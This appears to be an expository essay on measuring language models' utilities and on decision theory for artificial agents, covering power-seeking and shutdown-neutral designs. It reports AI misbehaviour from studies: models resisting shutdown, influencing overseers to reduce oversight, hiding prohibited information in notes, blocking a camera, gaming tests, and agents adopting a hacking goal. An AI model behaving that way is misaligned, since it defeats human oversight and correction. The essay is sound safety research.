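Suppose a model chooses "global poverty falls by 10%" over "you receive $500,000" in 17 of 20 trials. Means of 1.2 and 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 fit this well, because (1.2 − 0.2)/√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If other questions give "you receive a kayak" a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak about 99 per cent of the time. The researcher can then test this prediction by asking the model that question for the first time.

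The scale of these utilities comes from how consistently the model chooses one outcome over another. If it always gave the same answers, we could only rank the outcomes. The standard gamble gets its scale from choices between lotteries instead, so a further test is whether the two scales agree. An even chance of the $500,000 or the kayak should have a utility of (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3. If the model's choices between this lottery and other outcomes imply a utility of 0.1, they depart from expected utility by 0.4.

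### The Utility Engineering results

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this method in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025) to 18 models that anyone can download and 5 proprietary ones. The models included several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, they asked about roughly 9,000, concentrating on those whose order was still in doubt.

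More capable models were more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which correlated at 0.76 with how accurately the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they added a comparison with a program that answers at random. Fitted utilities predicted 50.3 per cent of its held-out choices and 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's.

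This is enough to make the utility function an informative summary. It depends only on 500 fixed descriptions and predicts answers that the researchers did not use to fit it, whereas a function that rewards an agent for following its own policy would fit any behaviour. The accuracy figure can overstate the fit, because a prediction counts as correct if it puts the right outcome first, even if it gives that outcome a 51 per cent chance and the model chooses it every time.

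The gap between the utility a model assigned to a lottery and the lottery's expected utility also shrank as models' MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.87). The trend was similar but weaker when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, its utility for "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average of its utilities for wins by particular candidates.

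Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. The logarithm turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. If a is 0.5 for both countries and b differs by 1.15, one life from one country is worth ten from the other. Halving the difference in b lowers the ratio to about three.

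Another result fits less well with stable utilities. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments along a hyperbola, as people often do. Suppose someone values $M due in t months at M / (1 + 0.1t). She prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in six months, because the later payment is worth only $812 to her. If both payments are delayed by two more years, they are worth $294 and $325 to her, so she prefers the $1,300. After two years, she will prefer the $1,000 again. The researchers always compared a delayed payment with an immediate one, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would reverse its preference like this.

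The February 2025 version of "Utility Engineering" concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and referred to "genuine internal utilities". The conference version dropped the word "genuine" from that phrase.

### Wording, order and forced answers

A fitted utility function would mean little if it changed with trivial details of how the question was presented. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, changing the option labels and placing them after long software logs. The fitted utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the two models have a stable overall ranking, but even with a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes, many outcomes of similar utility could still switch order.

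The order of the options mattered more. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently took the money when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to answer with a letter. In support of this, they found that counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, across a wide range of models.

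But the same answers could reflect a preferential gap. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should favour the money once the amount is slightly higher. Answering "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $4,000 would instead point to a gap. Amounts of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to distinguish the two. Averaging over both orders hides the difference, since it records an even split either way. The method also forces an answer to every question, which makes it poorly suited to finding out whether a model has a preference at all, though the researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness.

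Models also decline to answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, observe that they often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. Their own formula therefore includes a probability α that an answer is a coin toss:

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × (the probability if the model follows its ranking).

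If α is 0.4, a model that would follow its ranking 90 per cent of the time picks the higher-ranked option 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74 per cent of the time. Without the extra term, we would mistake some of its refusals for a weak preference.

### Several rankings in one model

This September 2026 paper mainly claims that the remaining inconsistencies have a pattern. Chawla and colleagues tested seven downloadable models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The final number in each name is the model's size in billions of adjustable parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

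If a model has one ranking and every item is equally noisy, its choices should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. A model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. On each task, nearly all the models broke this condition by more than chance would explain. They still did so with the wording and order of the questions fixed and the labels randomised.

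This does not rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they allowed some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 2. The model then picks A over B 84 per cent of the time but A over C only 69 per cent of the time, which breaks the condition even though its ranking of the outcomes never changes. Such a model can't produce a cycle in its majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more often. But Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

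Their explanation is that a model holds several internally consistent rankings and answers from one at a time. Regenwetter and colleagues explained Tversky's cycles in a similar way. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings to each model's choices and estimated how many it effectively used. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but if one of them is used only a tenth of the time, the count is about 1.4.

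| Model | Who to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 (unreliable fit) | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is a "parliament of thoughts" because it learns from millions of writers with incompatible values. Their results on factual questions make this doubtful as a general explanation. It took about four rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1's answers about half-lives, which are not a matter of values. The model may have several ways of guessing, and some of its moral answers may be guesses too. The researchers say only that models behave as if they had several rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough.

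A single ranking can predict nine choices in ten even if the remaining choices deviate from it systematically, so these results are compatible with the accuracy Mazeika and colleagues reported. But they are evidence against treating every deviation as noise.

Combining several rankings need not produce cycles. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network as a group of subagents. They take the logarithm of the probability each subagent gives an outcome as its utility, then add up these utilities. Suppose one subagent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. If the network followed one subagent at random, it would produce the middle outcome 19 per cent of the time. If it gave their utilities equal weight, it would produce that outcome about 51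 per cent of the time. The sum is a single utility function, so a network that always combined its subagents this way would have no cycles. GPT-OSS 20B's choices look more like the result of following one subagent at a time, or of subagents whose weights change with the question.

Instructions can change a model's ranking much more. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about American policies as various politicians would. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same network can therefore yield many different fitted utility functions, depending on its instructions.

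Further training also changes the ranking. The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,200 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Models also estimate other people's preferences inconsistently. Some systems ask a model how much a person would pay for things and then act on the answers. If the model estimates that someone would pay $60 for a tent and $40 for a stove, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the stove for the tent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues reported in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) that no single utility function faithfully summarises such judgements. Because the judgements are about someone else's preferences, this doesn't show that the models lack preferences of their own.

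### Whether preferred outcomes change what models do

A ranking that appears only when a model is asked to rank options would be little evidence of how it acts, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance when there are many options, but the choices were still hypothetical.

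In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman ran a harder test, reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities for saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

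They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
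| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so they had not already been doing their best. This contradicts a possible defence of the utilities, that a maximiser should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing if effort has no downside.

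However, models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so consequences can affect their work. In three of the four domains, both the high-ranked and the low-ranked outcomes were lives saved. The models may respond to whether an outcome is harmful, while their finer rankings have no effect on how hard they try.

Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study from the same year by Slama and colleagues, where models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice about where to donate is much closer to the original choice between outcomes than the quality of a translation is.

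### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how much a supposed goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that compares two predictions, one based on the assumption that the system pursues a given utility function with some degree of reliability, and the other on the assumption that all its available actions are equally likely. The score is the first prediction's gain in accuracy over the second, measured in logarithms. If the utility function favours the lift over the ramp, a robot that takes the lift half the time scores 0, one that takes it 90 per cent of the time scores 0.37, and one that always takes it scores log 2, or 0.69.

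This measure gives degrees of goal-directedness, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues' test of non-triviality gives only a yes or no. Because the measure is still based on behaviour, it can't distinguish the policy learner from the planner when they make the same choices.

For language models, a low score could also mean that the model lacks the ability to reach the goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in 2025. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on the separate parts of a task, estimated how well each model could do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than estimated. The test measures how fully a model pursues a goal it is given, not whether it has a goal of its own.

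### Consistent errors and scattered ones

When a model does something its developers did not want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference in January 2026. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

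Suppose two coding agents each pass half of ten tests on average. The first always passes the same five, so its error is 0.5, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in half of its runs. Its error is also 0.5, but this consists of 0.25 bias and 0.25 variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. On all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This might be because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same science question or software task. The longer runs were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar.

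Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent or slightly less so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 1/32 of that of a single answer, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

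Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this less strongly than it seems, because it counts rare failures as incoherent whatever their cause. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred and passed every other test would have an incoherence of 0.99. Bias doesn't always indicate a goal either, since a model that has learned a false claim gives the same wrong answer every time.

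The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think that training had significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They expect that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Newer systems have pursued unwanted goals through long tasks. Levine cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the company's site after another agent gave them that goal. One incident can't establish how common such behaviour is, but it shows that agents can stay consistent enough to pursue a harmful goal through a long task.

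### Looking inside the network

Several mechanisms could produce choices that a utility function fits well. The model might score both outcomes and compare the scores, compare the outcomes directly, or reproduce what people in its training data tend to say about such pairs. As with Zynda's engineers, observing more choices of the same kind would not show which mechanism the model uses.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for scores with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, trained to predict some quantity. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a probe to predict the outcome's fitted utility. The probe's predictions of the model's choices were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger network therefore contains information about an outcome's utility even when it is given no alternative,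 and a mechanism that only compared pairs would not need that information.

But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use to choose. Representing how welcome an event would be to most people helps a model predict text, because that affects what they write about it. Such a representation would correlate with the fitted utilities even if the model chose in some other way. Hayden and Niv raised the same problem about neurons that fire more for better juice.

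Researchers could test this by changing the activity that the probe reads, much as experimenters passed a current through the monkeys' neurons. If the activity represents the utility of a car, raising it should make GPT-4o, or a model like it, choose the car over larger sums of money. If the model also maximises expected utility, raising the car's utility by 1 should raise the utility of a 50% chance of getting the car by 0.5. If the representation guides the model's actions as well as its answers, the change should affect which tasks the model takes on, or how well it writes when a car is the prize. Existing tools may not be precise enough, since Levine describes the current technique for changing a model's internal activity as often brittle and unreliable.

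## What each view implies for decision theory and the theory of artificial agents

Decision theorists and AI engineers already rely on results that assume a utility function, regardless of what researchers eventually find inside trained networks. Only some of those results hold without that assumption.

### Rankings and plans

An expected-utility maximiser can score any situation it could reach by the highest expected utility it could achieve from there. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it therefore chooses its next step from a fixed ranking of the situations ahead. How it ranks two situations does not depend on what other options are available or on what it did earlier.

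The engineer's colleague, who has a preferential gap between the job and the start-up, has no such ranking. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives agents like him a weaker rule, which is to discard any option if they prefer another available one, then pick at random among the rest. If the colleague is offered the job, the start-up and the job with a pay cut, we can predict that he will discard the pay cut, but not which of the other two he will take. Dietrich and List's car buyer, who prefers some other car to each of the three, would discard them all and have none left to pick.

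A maximiser also has no reason to abandon the best plan partway through. To find a plan's expected utility, we multiply the probability of each event by the expected utility of what the plan prescribes after it, and add the results. If a different action were better after one of the events, putting it into the plan would raise the total, so the best plan already includes it.

The colleague can keep to his plans too, since they only settle choices where he has no preference. But he still behaves differently from a maximiser. Thornley, who comments online as EJT, gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for an improved B. An agent indifferent between A and B would accept the last trade.

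### Free information

Suppose a friend offers to test the start-up's product at no cost. The test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The engineer thinks the product is as likely to work as not, so a positive result would raise her probability that it works to 0.8, and a negative one would lower it to 0.2.

If she decides now, she stays, which is worth 0.6. If she takes the test, she will join after a positive result (worth 0.8) and stay after a negative one (worth 0.6). Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the test gives her an average of 0.7.

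A theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers a maximiser's expected utility. Each option's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after the possible results. Joining, for example, is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After each result she takes the option that is best by then, which is at least as good as the one she would choose today. In symbols, if V(a | s) is the expected utility of option a after result s, then

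maxₐ Σₛ P(s)·V(a | s) ≤ Σₛ P(s)·maxₐ V(a | s).

The left side is the value of deciding now and the right side is the value of seeing the test result first. The proof assumes that the test doesn't affect the product, that she updates her probabilities correctly and that her utilities stay the same.

Now give the same test to an engineer who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². After a positive result she values joining at 0.8² = 0.64, so she joins. Seen from today, taking the test therefore means a 0.4 chance of success, a 0.5 chance of keeping the job and a 0.1 chance of failure, which she values at

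0.9² × 0.6 + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.55.

Staying without the test is worth 0.6 to the engineer, so she turns down free information. Buchak has defended such refusals. There is a 0.1 chance that the test will mislead her into joining a start-up that fails, and someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight may not want to take that risk. But the test would not harm her if she could commit to staying whatever it showed, so she is avoiding her own later choice.

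She could instead value each test result at the value of the best option she will then have, 0.64 or 0.6. The test is then worth 0.6 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.61, and she accepts it. This means giving up the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities, and it doesn't always lead her to accept the test. If the job were worth only 0.1, she would value joining now at 0.25 and the test at 0.1 + 0.5² × 0.54 = 0.235.

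Good's theorem holds up better with preferential gaps. The engineer's two utility functions give staying in her job 0.4 and 0.7, so at even odds she has no preference. Both functions favour joining after a positive test result and staying after a negative one. A weaker test might raise the probability only to 0.65, which again leaves her with no preference. If she would then join, the second function rates the test at 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.675, less than the 0.7 it gives to staying now. She can avoid this by planning to stay even after a positive result, since she would not then prefer to join.

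### Where the power-seeking argument uses the model

Writers on AI risk often argue that advanced agents would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney's formal version of the argument assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption. He doubts the usual defence of this assumption, that others could exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility.

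He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no function excluded, and no chance of one that values everything equally. He then proves two main results:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
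- If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

To illustrate the second result, suppose an agent has fixed, equal chances of three outcomes, worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to it. Its expected utility is 0.53. In a more powerful position, it could move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Moving it from the worst to the best would raise its expected utility to 0.63. Any agent that doesn't value the three outcomes equally would also gain by moving probability from its worst outcome to its best. This agent would accept up to about a 16 per cent risk of the worst outcome to reach the more powerful position.

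The first result applies to survival, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it were destroyed. It also applies to free information, which the agent can always ignore, so Good's theorem is closely related.

Real choices usually close some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what utility maximisers will choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent eliminate any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where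 its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney therefore expects his results to predict most about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because almost any maximiser would want such power.

Much of this carries over to an agent with several utility functions. It prefers more power if that power lets it shift probabilities in a way that is better under all its functions. No such shift exists if the functions conflict completely, as when one is the reverse of another. The agent is also less clearly willing to take risks to gain power, because it prefers taking a risk only when the risk is worthwhile under every function.

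Even the first result can fail for a risk-weighted agent. Buchak's engineer turned down the free test, although it gave her more lotteries to choose from.

If an agent doesn't rank outcomes at all, the theorems don't apply. A robot that has only learned to take the lift may never do anything to gain power, or it may have learned to seek power because training rewarded it. Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions and might be averse to seeking power. He argues that if we know nothing about such an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so these agents might still seek power more often than not.

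That reply depends on our knowing little about the agent, but developers know a good deal about what they trained. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a related assumption in 2023, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. If shutting down is best under one function, it stops being best for a sufficiently patient agent when the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. There may be many such states, so most of the functions that fit would favour staying on.

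In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents generalise from what they have learned. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake will probably leave it alone, even if she has never seen one. Listing more ways she could misbehave with the snake doesn't make her much more likely to do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

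### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley accepts that developers may fail to give an agent good values and looks for a design that would be safe anyway. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Complete preferences make it difficult to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, because it will do so only when it is exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is indifferent between stopping today with five and stopping tomorrow with eight. If it finds a way to make nine by tomorrow, it prefers to keep running and has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it can make only seven, it has a reason to press the button itself.

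Thornley's solution is a very large preferential gap. He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory* and proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The paperclip agent would prefer nine paperclips to eight if both trajectories ended tomorrow, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer a trajectory ending tomorrow to one ending today. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean only that the agent chooses at random.

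An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use. Thornley replies that outside simple test environments a competent agent always gives some probability to each length, whatever it does, so it chooses between lotteries such as these:

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
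| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Resisting uses up resources that could have made one paperclip, so at either length the agent gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown. Resisting does make the longer trajectory more likely, but the agent doesn't prefer it to the shorter one. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally and so won't bribe anyone to bias the spin.

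This comparison doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one investment adds $1 to the user's account at step 1 and nothing afterwards, and another adds nothing at step 1 and $3 at step 2. The first is better if the agent stops after step 1, and the second is better if it stops after step 2. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for such cases, under which the agent adds up each investment's expected utilities for the different stopping times and ignores how probable those times are. The first investment totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

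The agent therefore still has a utility function for each length, on a common scale. Thornley notes that its preferences are complete in deployment, where it only compares lotteries that cover the same lengths. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. The design removes the goal of self-preservation, which most agents would have, but the agent could still pursue resources such as money or computing power, which are useful however long it runs.

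It also has exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown, although Thornley thinks it would find exact copies of itself much easier to make. Surviving an attempt to resist could also be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and lasts to step 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley answers that surviving with hardly any effort would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, such an attempt raises the agent's chance of lasting to step 2 from 0.1 to 0.1001.

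### Training for neutrality, and its cost

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for an episode length it has already chosen often. In a grid with two lengths, an agent that chose the long one in its first two rounds would have its next reward multiplied by 0.9 for choosing it again, or by about 1.11 for choosing the short one. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random each round and collecting the most valuable coins it can in that time.

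In new grids, these agents varied the length much more than conventionally trained agents, which almost never varied it. They also collected 74 per cent of the coins available at the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for conventionally trained agents. In 1,000 written versions of the problem, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times after this training. The conventionally trained version always chose the long one.

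Cullen and colleagues then offered the language models a chance to influence a human overseer, which would increase expected reward but reduce oversight. The conventionally trained model took the chance in 91 per cent of 100 prompts and the neutral one in 47 per cent. The neutral model did better, but Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would almost never take the chance. With two options, 47 per cent looks like random choice, which his argument about lotteries was supposed to rule out. Cullen and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether agents trained this way follow his rule under uncertainty.

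Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents collect less. If an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or one worth 4 in a longer game, a conventional agent gets 4 and a neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, they get 100 and 51. Both agents score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which only compares results from games of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off keeping his tax money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and answers that this reasoning is bad only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. His agent has no such preference about how long it lives.

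Both may be right, since an agent can be consistent and still give up something its owner wants. If an accident that destroys a delivery robot counts as the end of the robot's trajectory, a neutral robot would sacrifice nothing just to avoid one.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. He argues that an agent that cares about what people want will treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. He considers an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve maths problems and warned them that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing them to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance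 in three leading models by also telling them how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions and that the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes. However, Thornley's design is for agents that don't care what people want, and Thorstad's argument gives no reassurance about them.

### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2014 that an agent could work without goals of its own. His *approval-directed* agent, Arthur, takes whichever action his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. If Hugh would disapprove of resisting shutdown, Arthur doesn't resist, and nobody has to specify separately how he should respond to being shut down. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist any attempt to correct that goal, but Arthur would accept corrections that Hugh approved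 of.

The obvious worry is that Arthur can't do better than Hugh's judgement. Christiano answers that Hugh could use copies of Arthur to help him evaluate actions. Turner's objection to graders also applies, because the more actions Arthur considers, the more likely he is to find one that Hugh would overrate.

In January 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method based on a similar idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains each step only on that step's reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be.

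In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed the tests. Suppose easy tests get an approval reward of 0.5 and lead to a later reward of 1, while thorough tests get 0.8 and lead to 0.6. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 1.5 to 1.4. The training method MONA favours thorough tests because it trains the test-writing step on approval alone.

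Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training did teach the model to write tests that were too easy, and that MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to pass on prohibited information about applicants by hiding it in its notes. In a third, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, but ordinary training taught it to block a camera so that it could push in more. MONA also prevented both of these strategies, without anyone having to detect them first.

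The same mechanism can also make MONA miss better designs. Suppose an unfamiliar design gets 0.4 for approval and would lead to a later reward of 0.9, while a familiar one gets 0.6 and leads to 0.5. Ordinary training adds the two numbers and so favours the unfamiliar design, by 1.3 to 1.1, while MONA counts only approval and favours the familiar one. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to perform worse than ordinary training wherever overseers can't recognise a good step, but better than imitating people, since people can often judge work they couldn't produce.

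Both proposals still depend on evaluating outcomes. Hugh and MONA's overseer have to consider where an action will lead, and the agent acts on their verdict. This protects against plans that only the agent understands, but not against the overseer's mistakes about consequences.

### Proposals to widen the model

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks the theory of agents should describe how an agent comes to have unified goals. In a 2025 essay, *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, he treats agents as coalitions of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals. He hopes one theory can cover a mind, a company and a country.

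The standard way to combine subagents comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For the pizza committee, equal weights give mushroom 3, pepperoni 5 and anchovy 4, so John and David order pepperoni. But if David claims that anchovy is worth 6 to him instead of 3, its total rises to 7 and he gets his favourite. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that give subagents a reason to be honest, and he doubts that a coalition using one would behave like a single maximiser. His essay sets out a research programme, not a finished theory. The model that he, Lee and Kondor built from subagents' log probabilities makes part of the programme precise, but a subagent that exaggerated would still shift the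 total in its favour.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, criticises the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore be aligned with them. It argues that people's reasons can't always be put on one scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish decent preferences from cruel ones. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A general assistant would then refuse to help one user defraud another because the standards for assistants forbid it, even if helping would satisfy people's preferences better overall.

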